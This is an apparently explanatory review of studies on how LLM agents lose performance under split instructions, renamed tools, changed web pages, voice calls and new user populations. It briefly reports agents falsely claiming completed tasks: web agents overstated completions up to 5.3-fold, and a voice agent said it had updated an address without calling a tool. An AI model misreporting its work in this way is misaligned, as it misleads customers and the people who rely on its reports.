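In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, using only the four kinds of task that have a right answer: Python, databases, tool calls and mathematics. They revealed the pieces of each instruction in a logical order, so that confusion about the order could not explain the result. On GPT-4o-mini, which both teams tested, the scores for split instructions were similar, at 50.4% and 53.6%. The table gives averages over the same four tasks for other models.

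| Model | Tested by | Complete instruction | In pieces | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Laban and colleagues | 59.6% | 32.6% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | Laban and colleagues | 93.0% | 59.1% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | Laban and colleagues | 94.0% | 63.1% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Laban and colleagues | 95.7% | 53.1% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | 91.1% | 48.5% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Liu and colleagues | 94.7% | 60.8% | 0.64 |

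More capable models still had the problem in early 2026. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, kept a smaller share of its score than GPT-4o did. DeepSeek's model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did no better than GPT-4o.

Multi-turn conversations do not always cause this loss. Laban and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document two sentences at a time, and neither lost much performance. A later message can make an earlier answer wrong in the other tasks, but in translation it only adds more text to translate.

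The drop in performance may also be smaller for customer-service agents. Customers in τ-bench also explain their requests over several turns, yet the best text agents of early 2026 completed about 85% of its tasks. Those agents have a written policy and can look up an order instead of guessing its contents. Laban and colleagues gave the models they tested very little background and did not tell them that the request would arrive in parts.

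### How an early guess persists

One published conversation shows a model going wrong step by step. The complete problem is easy. Andrew has made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. Each mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and a normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories and a normal blueberry muffin has 450. The pastries therefore contain $200 \times 200 + 300 \times 150 = 85{,}000$ calories in total.

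The simulated user opens by asking only for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, assumes that there are four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and makes up their calorie counts instead of asking which pastries Andrew has.

Next, the user mentions the 200 cinnamon rolls. The model adds them to its list as a fifth kind and guesses 85 calories each. It adds the 300 muffins as a sixth kind, at 120 calories each. When the user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the usual calories, the model lowers its calorie estimate for the croissant it had invented.

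The last two messages supply the real calorie counts. The model correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and, in its final reply, 45,000 for the muffins. It then stops, and the grader records 45,000 as its answer.

By this point, the calculation no longer includes the croissant. The model keeps only the format of its first reply, a list in which each new message updates one entry, and never returns to the total that the user asked for. Laban and colleagues attribute this to the clutter created by the early assumptions. That is plausible, but a single conversation can't rule out that such a small model would have left out the total anyway.

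### Why models lose their way

Laban and colleagues argue that models answer too soon and then rely too much on their own wrong answers. On the Python and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it made it in the last fifth. This correlation doesn't show that answering early lowers the score, because a model that waits also has more information when it first answers. The finished work also contained traces of earlier attempts. Correct Python programs were 27% longer when the instruction was split across the conversation than when it was given all at once.

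Liu and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that the model misreads what the user wants. Training rewards models for being helpful, so a model given an incomplete request fills in the gaps with what a typical user would want. If the user then adds a detail without objecting, the model treats this as approval of its guess. The simulated user in these experiments seldom objects, because it is instructed to be lazy and say as little as possible. A real person would probably have questioned a detail the model made up.

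Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that more capable models cannot solve the problem, because the information needed to understand the user is missing from the conversation. By the end of a split conversation, the user has supplied all the information, and the models tested by Laban and colleagues did well when they received the same information in one message. The only thing left unclear is whether the user accepts the model's earlier guesses, and that question arises only because the model made them, so the two explanations overlap.

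In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear request before the first model answered. This raised average scores by 20 to 24 points. A tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points, so forgetting is probably not the main cause. The second model had to use only what the user had said and ignore the AI's replies, so its rewriting both made the request clearer and removed the old guesses. The improvement is therefore consistent with both explanations and doesn't show which is right.

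Separating the explanations requires changing the old replies without changing the user's words, and clarifying the user's words without removing the old replies.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of finished conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three other models. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 over 2,973 conversations. Filler text as long as the original replies worked about as well on a smaller sample, so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation.

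A gain of 2.7 points is small, given that splitting the instruction had clearly lowered the score in about a third of the conversations. The gain may understate the harm from bad replies, because the method also deletes useful ones. For example, if the model asked "Which account?" and the user answered "The second one", deleting the question makes the answer hard to interpret.

Li and colleagues also selected 237 conversations with a clear loss and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements made no difference, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one raised the score. On tasks with a right answer, 48.4% of the conversations had at least one replacement that turned failure into success. Luck could produce a similar figure. If each of the roughly six replays per conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, 47% of conversations would have at least one success. To check this,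 the researchers replayed some of the Qwen3-14B conversations unedited. The edited versions did better, so luck does not fully explain the result for that model.

Laban and colleagues tried the opposite change on GPT-4o, keeping its old replies and restating the whole request in a final message. Its average score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, about half the gap to the 93.0% it reached with complete instructions. The final message also said that the model's earlier answers were wrong, which may explain some of the gain.

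Both explanations therefore seem partly right, because a clear request helps even when the old replies remain, and some old replies do harm even when the user's words stay the same. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would need to make both changes, separately and together, to the same conversations.

### Customers who change their goal

The user in these experiments wants the same thing from beginning to end, but a real customer may call to unlock a bank card and then decide to dispute a payment. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks for banks, airlines and shops, about half of them adapted from τ²-bench. In tasks where the goal changes, the simulated customer works through a fixed list of goals, moving to the next after a few turns, after receiving some help, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

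On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of these changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. An agent counted as having recovered if it acknowledged the new goal and did not pass the customer to a human, even if it then failed to do what the customer wanted. Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o but had a higher success score, 69.9% against 59.5%. This score gives partial credit for taking correct actions, following the rules and telling the customer what they need to know.

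Agents also repeated themselves. On the new shop tasks, Rana and colleagues counted 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls as redundant. The measure includes exact repeats within three turns, but it also penalises more than two calls to the same function, so an agent could be penalised for looking up three different orders even when the customer's request required it.

These results are weaker evidence about cause than those from the split instructions. Rana and colleagues compared new tasks with older ones, rather than running each task with and without a change of goal, and the new tasks may be easier or harder for other reasons. GPT-4o's airline score was about 5 points lower on the new tasks, but Claude's was over 9 points higher. If changes of goal were what made the tasks difficult, both scores should have been lower.

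A change of goal is not a perturbation, because it also changes the correct outcome. If a customer asks to unlock a card and then to file a dispute, an agent that only unlocks the card has failed a longer task. To count this as brittleness, researchers would need to show that the agent can handle each request by itself and fails only when one follows the other. The customers in these tasks also usually announce the change. A customer who switched problems without saying so would probably be harder to follow.

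### Cues about who is asking

Some experiments keep the request the same and change only the impression the user gives. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a short conversation before questions from HealthBench, a test of medical advice. In the conversation, a simulated user hints at their first language, education or health insurance, or writes in an assertive or hesitant style. The last message is the original question, word for word.

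Kondrup and colleagues tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Mistral families. They used a language model to grade the answers and counted how many good answers became bad after the added conversation. The rate reached more than 17%.

The comparison can't establish that these models give worse medical advice to some groups of people. Suppose a model has an 83% chance of answering each question well on any attempt. If it answers every question twice, 17% of the answers that were good the first time will be bad the second time, even if the user is the same. The figure needs to be compared with the rate at which answers change when the same question is repeated unchanged.

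Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the social cues from that of a longer conversation. In their other tests, irrelevant remarks added to the health questions spoiled 27.2% of good answers, which gives some reason to suspect that extra text may worsen answers whatever its content. A fairer test would compare two conversations of the same length that differ only in the cue, such as whether the user's first language is Quechua or English.

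A change in the answer is a fault only if it gives the patient worse advice, and some changes could be improvements. For example, a doctor might suggest a cheaper treatment to someone without insurance, or use simpler words with someone still learning English.

### How often real customers do this

The practical effect of split requests depends on how many customers make them, which the experiments do not measure. GPT-5.2 scored 91.1% without split requests and 48.5% with them, so its overall success would be about 87% if a tenth of customers split their requests and about 70% if half did.

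The success rate with split requests could also be lower with real people. Laban and colleagues think their simulation underestimates the problem, because their simulated user always supplies every detail by the end. Real users misunderstand terms, lose patience and leave things out. Laban and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which people had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and did so only 34% of the time.

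Real users, however, can notice a mistake and correct it, which the simulated user rarely did. A customer who sees the agent processing the wrong order is likely to say so. Li and colleagues replayed recorded messages, so their results show how a model responds to its own history when the user cannot react.

The paraphrases have a similar limitation. GPT-4o imitates a hurried customer by adding typos and leaving out capitals, but people also write in dialect, mix languages or describe a product by its appearance because they don't know its name. A company could estimate from its own chat logs how often customers do each of these things. It would still need to test the agent on messages real people wrote to learn whether they cause as large a drop as GPT-4o's paraphrases do.

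## Experiments that change the tools or the interface

An agent can also fail when its users behave as before but the software around it changes, such as when a developer renames a tool, a website moves a button, or a company puts its chat agent on the phone. In most experiments on such changes, the agent receives a single instruction and then shops, plays a text game or operates apps. These experiments test the actions an agent takes for a user, and only the voice experiments also test conversation.

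### Renaming an agent's actions

Developers often fine-tune a small model on recorded sequences of actions from a stronger model completing tasks in a test environment. The small model usually scores higher afterwards. It may have learned what each action does, or only which words to write in that environment, and its score would be the same either way.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, designed a protocol called PIPE to tell the two apart. An agent's prompt normally lists each action's name, a description of what it does and the format for calling it. PIPE changes only the names:

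1. A program between the agent and the environment replaces the action names in all the text the agent receives. One version uses synonyms, so "click" becomes "press" and "go to" becomes "navigate to". The other uses meaningless symbols such as "z1" and "z2". The descriptions stay.
2. When the agent calls a renamed action, the program translates the name back, so the environment responds as it always did.
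3. If the agent uses an old name, the program returns an error.
4. The researchers run the same tasks with the original names, the synonyms and the symbols, and compare the three scores.

Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. The environments include an online shop (WebShop), text games about household chores (ALFWorld) and science experiments (SciWorld), databases, and Wordle.

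The largest drop was on WebShop. AgentLM-14B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned on recordings from AgentBench, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. The smaller and larger AgentLM models also fell, from above 50 to below 3. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that the fine-tuning caused the collapse. The AgentGym results are better evidence, because Gu and colleagues tested the same four open models (two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3) before and after fine-tuning. The untuned models lost an average of 1.9 points across the ten environments and both kinds of renaming, while the tuned models lost 8.1. More than half of the tuned models' loss came from ALFWorld and SciWorld.

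A general model can also be very brittle in one environment without any known fine-tuning on that environment's action names. GPT-5-mini, a general model from 2025, scored 36.2 on AgentBench's WebShop with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with symbols. On AgentGym's version of WebShop, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of renaming. Its average change on the other nine AgentGym environments was close to zero.

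### How much of a benchmark gain survives

ALFWorld shows how renaming can reverse the apparent benefit of fine-tuning. These are the success rates of Qwen3-14B on its 200 tasks:

| | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50.5% | 49% | 45% |
| After fine-tuning | 55% | 44% | 36% |
| Difference (points) | +4.5 | −5 | −9 |

The retained gain (the improvement under the new conditions divided by the original improvement) is $-5/4.5 = -1.1$ with synonyms and $-9/4.5 = -2.0$ with symbols. Both are negative, so a company that picked the tuned model for its benchmark score and later renamed its tools would have been better off with the untuned one.

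The exact ratios are not very reliable because the original gain is so small. With one attempt at each of 200 tasks, the margin of error on a difference between two independent scores near 50% is about 10 points. The ratios for Gemma 3 12B are more reliable because fine-tuning raised its ALFWorld score by more, from 22.5% to 46%. Most of that gain also depended on the names. With synonyms, the tuned model scored 31.5% and the untuned one 25%, a retained gain of 0.28. With symbols, the tuned model scored 13% and the untuned one 27%, a retained gain of −0.60.

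On AgentGym's WebShop, nearly all of the benefit of fine-tuning survived when the actions were renamed. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score from 9.6 to 88.9 under the original names. The tuned model still scored 84.0 with synonyms and 81.8 with symbols, against less than 10 for the untuned one, so the retained gain was 0.94 and 0.91 respectively. A higher benchmark score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect a skill that survives renaming or mostly familiarity with the action names, and the two cannot be distinguished from the score under the original names.

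Gu and colleagues suggest that models learn what actions mean when an environment has few actions and plenty of examples, and memorise their names when it has many actions. This fits AgentGym, where PIPE renames 2 actions in WebShop, 13 in ALFWorld and 26 in SciWorld. It does not explain AgentLM's collapse, because AgentBench's WebShop also has only two actions. The base models and the recordings also differed, and either could matter more than the number of actions.

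The length of training can also affect brittleness. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the AgentBench recordings, its scores on database tasks at first improved with the original action names but worsened with renamed ones. Further training narrowed this gap, so a developer who saved the model with the best early score would have kept a more brittle one. On SciWorld, the gap persisted through all eight passes.

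### Interface Reliance

Some tuned models kept using the old names even after error messages gave the new ones. In one WebShop task, the agent wrote "click" to choose a filter, received an error that listed "press" as the correct name, and wrote "click" again. On SciWorld, the tuned Gemma 3 4B made 13 to 14 calls with old names per task, while the untuned model made almost none.

To measure this preference directly, Gu and colleagues offered agents the old name and a synonym for every action at the same time. Both names worked. If an agent uses old names $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ times and new names $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ times in task $k$, its Interface Reliance over $K$ tasks is

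$$IR = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

A value of 1 means no preference, and 3 means that the agent typically used the old names about three times as often as the new ones. Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. The logarithm keeps one long task from dominating the result. If an agent makes one call by a new name in one task and 20 calls by old names in another, the two ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but the Interface Reliance is 3.2. The researchers also ran every test twice, once with the old names listed first and once with the new names first, because a model may favour the names it reads first.

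Before fine-tuning, the four open models had values from 0.2 to 0.9 on SciWorld, so if anything they preferred the synonyms. After fine-tuning, the values ranged from 2.7 to 7.7. On Wordle, the values stayed close to 1.

An agent with a low Interface Reliance can still do badly without the old names. Two AgentLM models had values of 1.00 and 0.93 on AgentBench's WebShop, where renaming reduced their scores almost to zero. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B had a value of only 1.13 on ALFWorld and used a forbidden old name about 0.3 times per task, yet its score fell by 11 points with synonyms and 19 with symbols. Continued use of old names can explain only part of such a loss. Fine-tuning may also have made the model worse at following descriptions in its prompt, but these measurements can't show whether it did.

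### Why frontier models handled altered tool formats

Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the general models they tested, which included models released as late as spring 2026, performed almost as well on τ-bench when the tool and data formats changed. This result does not contradict the collapse of AgentLM, because the two experiments made different changes and tested different models.

The changes were milder than PIPE's, because they left the words in a name recognisable instead of replacing the name with something like "z1". The models were also general-purpose and had probably learned from many kinds of software, whereas AgentLM learned from recordings of a few environments with fixed names. Gu and colleagues' untuned models also mostly worked after renaming.

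These two explanations are hard to separate without giving frontier models the harder version of the test, and GPT-5-mini's result with symbols is a reason to do that. A high score after a mild change of format is weak evidence that an agent would cope with a completely new set of tools.

### Changed pages and pop-ups

Agents that use websites and apps face a wider range of changes, because they have to find the right button before pressing it. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 149 tasks, such as filling in forms and filtering search results, on ten websites built for the study. Eight general models attempted every task on the normal sites and under six kinds of change, using screenshots and the page's code, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The scores below are the share of checkpoints passed, so an agent gets credit for a partly completed task.

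| Condition | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal page | 54% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Redundant and hidden code | 50% | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| Moved, rotated or resized elements | 46% | 49.1% | 41.6% |
| 35% chance that an action fails | 46% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Double-click needed, with a notice | 31% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Double-click needed, no notice | 26% | 23.4% | 28.9% |

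Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition. They needed 7 steps on the normal pages and at most about 10 on the changed ones, so the agents' losses count as brittleness. The step limit explains some of these losses. GPT-5.2 averaged 66 steps on the normal pages and 96 when it had to discover the double-click rule, which means it often ran out of steps. A higher limit might have raised its score, but the students needed less than one extra step on average to work out the rule.

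With the double-click rule in force, the agents also reported completing up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had, so a customer could be told that an order had gone through when it had not.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks with 42 kinds of disruption, including pop-ups, delayed loading, incoming calls and fake search bars. Six of the seven agents ran on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at a task, with up to ten steps per attempt, and passed the task if any attempt succeeded. A person could finish the sampled tasks within ten steps despite the disruptions.

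All seven agents did worse with disruptions. The best web agent fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and the worst from 31.3% to 17.9%, though both used GPT-5.5. Without disruptions, the two phone agents, also on GPT-5.5, each completed 14 of the 35 tasks. With disruptions, one completed 9 and the other 3. The scaffold must account for much of this difference, since the model was the same, although chance may have contributed with only 35 tasks. The results count the best of three attempts, which makes every agent look more dependable than it is.

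Both experiments suggest that agents cope better with changes in how a page looks than in how it behaves. In the test by Wu and colleagues, agents succeeded 16% less often under visual disruptions and 35% less often under timing disruptions. The agents also acted less safely. The share of runs in which the Claude agent avoided every unsafe action the researchers had listed for the task fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

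Appearance can still greatly affect a particular model's performance. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar and a messenger, and made versions with dark themes, hard-to-read fonts, German text, long descriptions or misleading content. Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. Kimi-VL, a small open model, averaged 63% success in its best version of the apps and 4% in its worst. It did worst with German text or deliberately misleading descriptions. The success of UI-TARS, a model specialised in operating screens, fell most with a dark theme.

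Larger general models also varied across versions of the interface. GPT-4o's success rate at sending a message ranged from 0% to 42%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 20% to 75%. These ranges exaggerate the effect of the design because each compares the best and worst of eight versions on one task, with only a few runs per version, and chance alone would spread such scores widely. Some versions also contained a false notice that the task was already complete, which is closer to an attack than to a redesign.

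All three teams used artificial changes. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that such tests cover synthetic or temporary changes and leave out lasting personal ones. An agent that passes these tests could still struggle with a phone whose owner has rearranged every screen and collected years of messages.

### Updated websites

Website designs also change over the years. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) recreated an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, most modelled on web design from different eras. The content and the 231 goals stayed the same, but search boxes moved, menus appeared and the steps needed to finish a task changed. People completed about 97% of the tasks.

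The agents here were small open models, chosen so that the researchers could train them. Without extra training, Qwen3-VL 8B was less affected by redesigns when it read a text outline of the page than when it worked from screenshots with labelled elements. It completed between 19% and 28% of tasks with the outline, depending on the version, and between 3% and 21% with the screenshots. The redesigns had changed the page's appearance much more than its underlying text.

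Ishmam and Marino then fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on recordings from the oldest version of the sites. Its success rate on that version rose only from 22.0% to 23.0%, while on the modern fifth version it fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.4% to 18.1% on the oldest version and from 0.8% to 7.1% on the fifth, a retained gain of 0.36. As with renamed actions, the benefit of narrow fine-tuning can partly carry over to a changed interface, or the training can make a model worse there.

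Training on five versions worked better. Qwen3 4B then completed 29.7% of tasks on the sixth version, which it had not trained on, up from 23.0% before training. Its average gain on the five training versions was 11.4 points, so about 0.6 of the improvement carried over to the sixth. Part of the benefit probably came from having more recordings rather than more varied ones. On the fifth version, the model trained on all five scored 31.0%, while the model trained on that version alone scored 20.1%. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would need to train both models on the same number of recordings.

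### From text to voice

Moving from chat to telephone changes what the agent receives and when it has to respond. For *𝜏-voice*, Sierra turned the simulated customer's text into speech with seven synthetic voices and sent it to the agent in fifth-of-a-second slices, so both sides could talk at once. Clean calls used American accents and no background noise. Realistic calls added other accents, traffic, ringing phones, lost fragments of audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room. The agents were general voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026.

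How much performance drops from text to voice depends on the text model used as the baseline. GPT-5, which can reason at length before it replies, completed 85% of the 278 tasks in text, while the best voice agent completed 51% on clean calls. GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, completed 54% in text. Much of the gap to GPT-5 may therefore come from the need to answer quickly rather than from speech itself. Results also vary by setting. In telecom, xAI's voice agent completed 58% of tasks, while GPT-4.1 completed 34% in text.

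To compare kinds of call with the same voice models, Sierra added the difficulties separately and then together on the 114 retail tasks:

| Calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

OpenAI's agent did best on clean calls but lost the most when Sierra added every difficulty, with a retention ratio of 0.63 against 0.81 for xAI's. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by only 1. A shop with many customers who speak accented English would have had good reason to prefer Google's agent to xAI's, even though the two did about equally well on clean calls.

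Differences of a few points in this table could be chance. Interruptions appear to have helped xAI's agent slightly, and it did better with all three difficulties than with accents alone. Neither result makes much sense as a real effect. The accents were synthetic, and Sierra treats the accent results as indicative only. *Talk2Agent* (2026) makes it possible to test agents on real speech, using almost 32 hours of recordings of people giving them instructions, but its tasks involve operating computers rather than serving customers.

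Two raters examined 91 failed conversations to find out why they failed. Some came from tasks that text models could do but most voice agents could not, and the rest from tasks that most voice agents could do only on clean calls. The raters blamed the agent for 79% of the failures in the first group and 90% in the second, and the simulated customer for the others. Agents often misheard a name or email address, even when the customer spelled it letter by letter, so they could not identify the customer and could do nothing else. Reasoning errors were at least as common as mishearing in both groups, and one agent told a customer that it had updated a shipping address when it had not called any tool.

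Each voice agent also had trouble with turn-taking. OpenAI's replied quickly, but it correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs of agreement and asides that needed no response. xAI's interrupted the customer about 84 times per 100 turns. Typed chat doesn't test either ability, so a good chat score doesn't show that an agent is ready for phone calls.

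## Experiments that train on some users or topics and test on others

To study how models handle unfamiliar users and topics, researchers usually fine-tune a small open model on one set of users or topics and test it on another, because developers disclose little about the training data of commercial models.

### WildChat prompts by time, user and place

LENS, a framework by Seegmiller and Preum, trains and tests on different groups of real messages from WildChat. WildChat contains one million queries sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who shared them in exchange for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message and first reply from 479,000 English conversations and divided these pairs in three ways.

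| Division | Groups | Training prompts per model | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 equal periods, called "months" | 10,000 | 64 |
| Users | 8 groups, by when a user first appeared and how many queries they sent per day | 10,000 | 56 |
| Places | 9 cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo | 5,000 | 72 |

Each of the 192 pairings matches a training population with a different test population. In one, a copy of a model learns from prompts sent from Tokyo, and a second copy, the "oracle", learns from prompts sent from California. Both learn to imitate the replies OpenAI's models gave, then answer the same 100 new prompts from California. For each prompt, GPT-4o picks the better answer or declares a tie.

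Fine-tuning three base models (Llama 3 8B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5) on each of 27 training sets produced 81 models. The judge compared 57,600 pairs of answers.

### How MAUVE measures a shift

Seegmiller and Preum measure how much two populations' prompts differ mainly with MAUVE, a score originally developed to compare machine-written text with human text. They use 1,000 prompts from each population. The language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar prompts getting similar numbers, and an algorithm then sorts the prompts into clusters, which might be coding questions or requests for stories. Each population gets a histogram, $P$ for one and $Q$ for the other, showing the share of its prompts in each cluster.

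MAUVE then blends the histograms in every proportion and checks how well each blend stands in for the originals:

$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q, \qquad x_\lambda=e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)}, \qquad y_\lambda=e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two histograms are identical and grows the more they differ, and $c$ is a constant. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points $(x_\lambda, y_\lambda)$ trace a curve. MAUVE is the area under that curve, and a lower score means a larger shift. The score is 1 if both populations fill the clusters in the same proportions, and about 0.004 (at the usual setting of $c=5$) if they have no cluster in common.

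Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. The average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 over time and 0.05 between places.

### What a 73% loss means

Seegmiller and Preum report that models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons with an oracle model trained on the new population's own prompts. This figure does not measure how much worse the models' answers were.

Even two equally good models lose many such comparisons. If 15% are ties, the other 85% split evenly, so each model loses 42.5%. The average of 73% also hides a large difference between the three divisions:

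| Division | Lost | Won | Tied | Share lost, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| User groups | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Places | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

In the division by time, the older model did only slightly worse than an equally good model would have. The losses between user groups and between places are far too large to be due to chance. Differences in overall model quality can't explain them either, because every model in those two divisions was the oracle for its own population and the outsider for the rest. A generally better model would have won many of its comparisons as an outsider, and almost none did.

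The loss rate measures how often an answer was worse, but not by how much. A model whose answers were always slightly worse could lose every comparison if the judge noticed the difference. Seegmiller and Preum also don't report a loss rate for two models trained on random samples of the same population, which would show how the judge treats equally good models.

### Why the losses differ so much

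The shift between user groups was the smallest on MAUVE and on the other three measures Seegmiller and Preum tried, yet its loss rate was about twice that of the shift over time. MAUVE is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a shift will do, at least when comparing different kinds of shift. It did better for shift over time alone, where both the measured shift and the loss rate grew as the time between training and test data increased.

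This is partly because the oracle had a smaller advantage in the time comparisons. When a model trained on months 0 to 2 is tested on month 5, its oracle has trained on months 0 to 5, so about half of the oracle's prompts come from the same months as the older model's, and only about a sixth come from month 5. In the other two divisions, all of the oracle's prompts come from the test population.

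Repetition by a few heavy users may also have raised the loss rates between groups and places. When Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from the user groups, one heavy user's template, which asks for a "VERY SHORT, CONCISE & CLEAR" message, appeared several times. They had removed exact duplicates, but the same template with a new message pasted in counts as a new prompt. An oracle could therefore train on dozens of prompts nearly identical to those it is tested on.

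Both of the published requests from Pennsylvania are for scripts about college sport, and both from Massachusetts are for "vividly detailed" stories. Each pair could easily have come from one person. If so, some of the measured difference between places is a difference between a few individuals. Training the oracle on some people in Pennsylvania and testing it on others there would show how much.

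The division by place has other weaknesses. Seegmiller and Preum used IP addresses to identify and locate users, so everyone in an office can count as one user, and someone on a VPN can appear to be in another country. The language filter also let through some prompts in other languages, including a published one from Paris in French. Real differences in dialect and culture probably contribute to the results too, but this design can't separate them from the other causes.

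Two facts reduce the worry that GPT-4o, as the judge, favours whichever answer comes first or answers that resemble its own. Both models in each pair were trained on OpenAI replies, and GPT-4o rated the models nearly equal in the comparison over time, where a general bias would also have appeared.

The experiment covers only first messages, so it doesn't test how models handle follow-up questions or look up orders, which is a larger limitation for customer service.

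### Role-playing models

Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, tested longer conversations. A role-playing model speaks as a character, such as a historical figure, and adapts to a description of the user. They fine-tuned 11 Qwen and Llama models on about 5,000 four-turn conversations between English-speaking users and real-life characters, then changed one part at a time:

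- **The user** became German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean.
- **The character** came from fiction instead of real life.
- **The dialogue** combined two conversations into one of eight turns, or changed a word or phrase in the last question so that it needed a different answer.

Three language models judged the replies against reference answers. Performance fell further as the shift grew, and it fell most when the user changed.

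Li and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the loss, measured by how much information the replies carry about the user, character and conversation, compared with the reference replies:

$$\text{loss} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,\hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D_{\text{user}}}+\sqrt{D_{\text{character}}}+\sqrt{D_{\text{dialogue}}}\right)+8\Delta^{1/4}$$

Each $D$ is the distance between the training and test versions of that part, $\hat{H}$ is the greatest uncertainty about a reply, and $\Delta$ reflects how far the model's replies are from the reference ones. The formula lets researchers add up the three shifts, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. Even if $\Delta$ is only 0.0001, the last term is 0.8.

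A change of user was the riskiest by this limit too. But the new users differed in language as well as background, because language models wrote their descriptions and conversations in languages such as German and Korean. A model fine-tuned only on English could do worse because it writes worse Korean. Korean users who write in English would test more fairly whether the model adapts to a new kind of person.

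Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, was the only method that consistently reduced the estimated risk. Adding more machine-written conversations to the training data helped only in some cases.

### From one service to another

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models as customer-service agents on about 2,000 recorded conversations with tool use, then applied reinforcement learning on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks with GPT-4o as the customer. It tested the agents on τ²-bench, including its telecom tasks, which the reinforcement learning did not use.

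| Qwen3-32B | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% |

Fine-tuning on recordings raised scores in retail and airline but lowered them in telecom, much as it did for agents whose actions had new names. The 8B and 14B models also scored lower in telecom after this stage. Reinforcement learning more than made up the loss. Over both stages, the 32B model gained an average of 19.5 points in retail and airline and 3.5 in telecom, a retained gain of 0.18. The 14B model's retained gain was 0.15.

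These ratios may understate how much carried over. The retail and airline tests closely resemble the training tasks, so memorisation may have inflated the gains there. The telecom tasks also differ in more than topic, because the customer has tools too and the agent has to guide their use. The 32B model still made more partial progress on telecom tasks after training, meeting 45.1% of the criteria, up from 23.7%.

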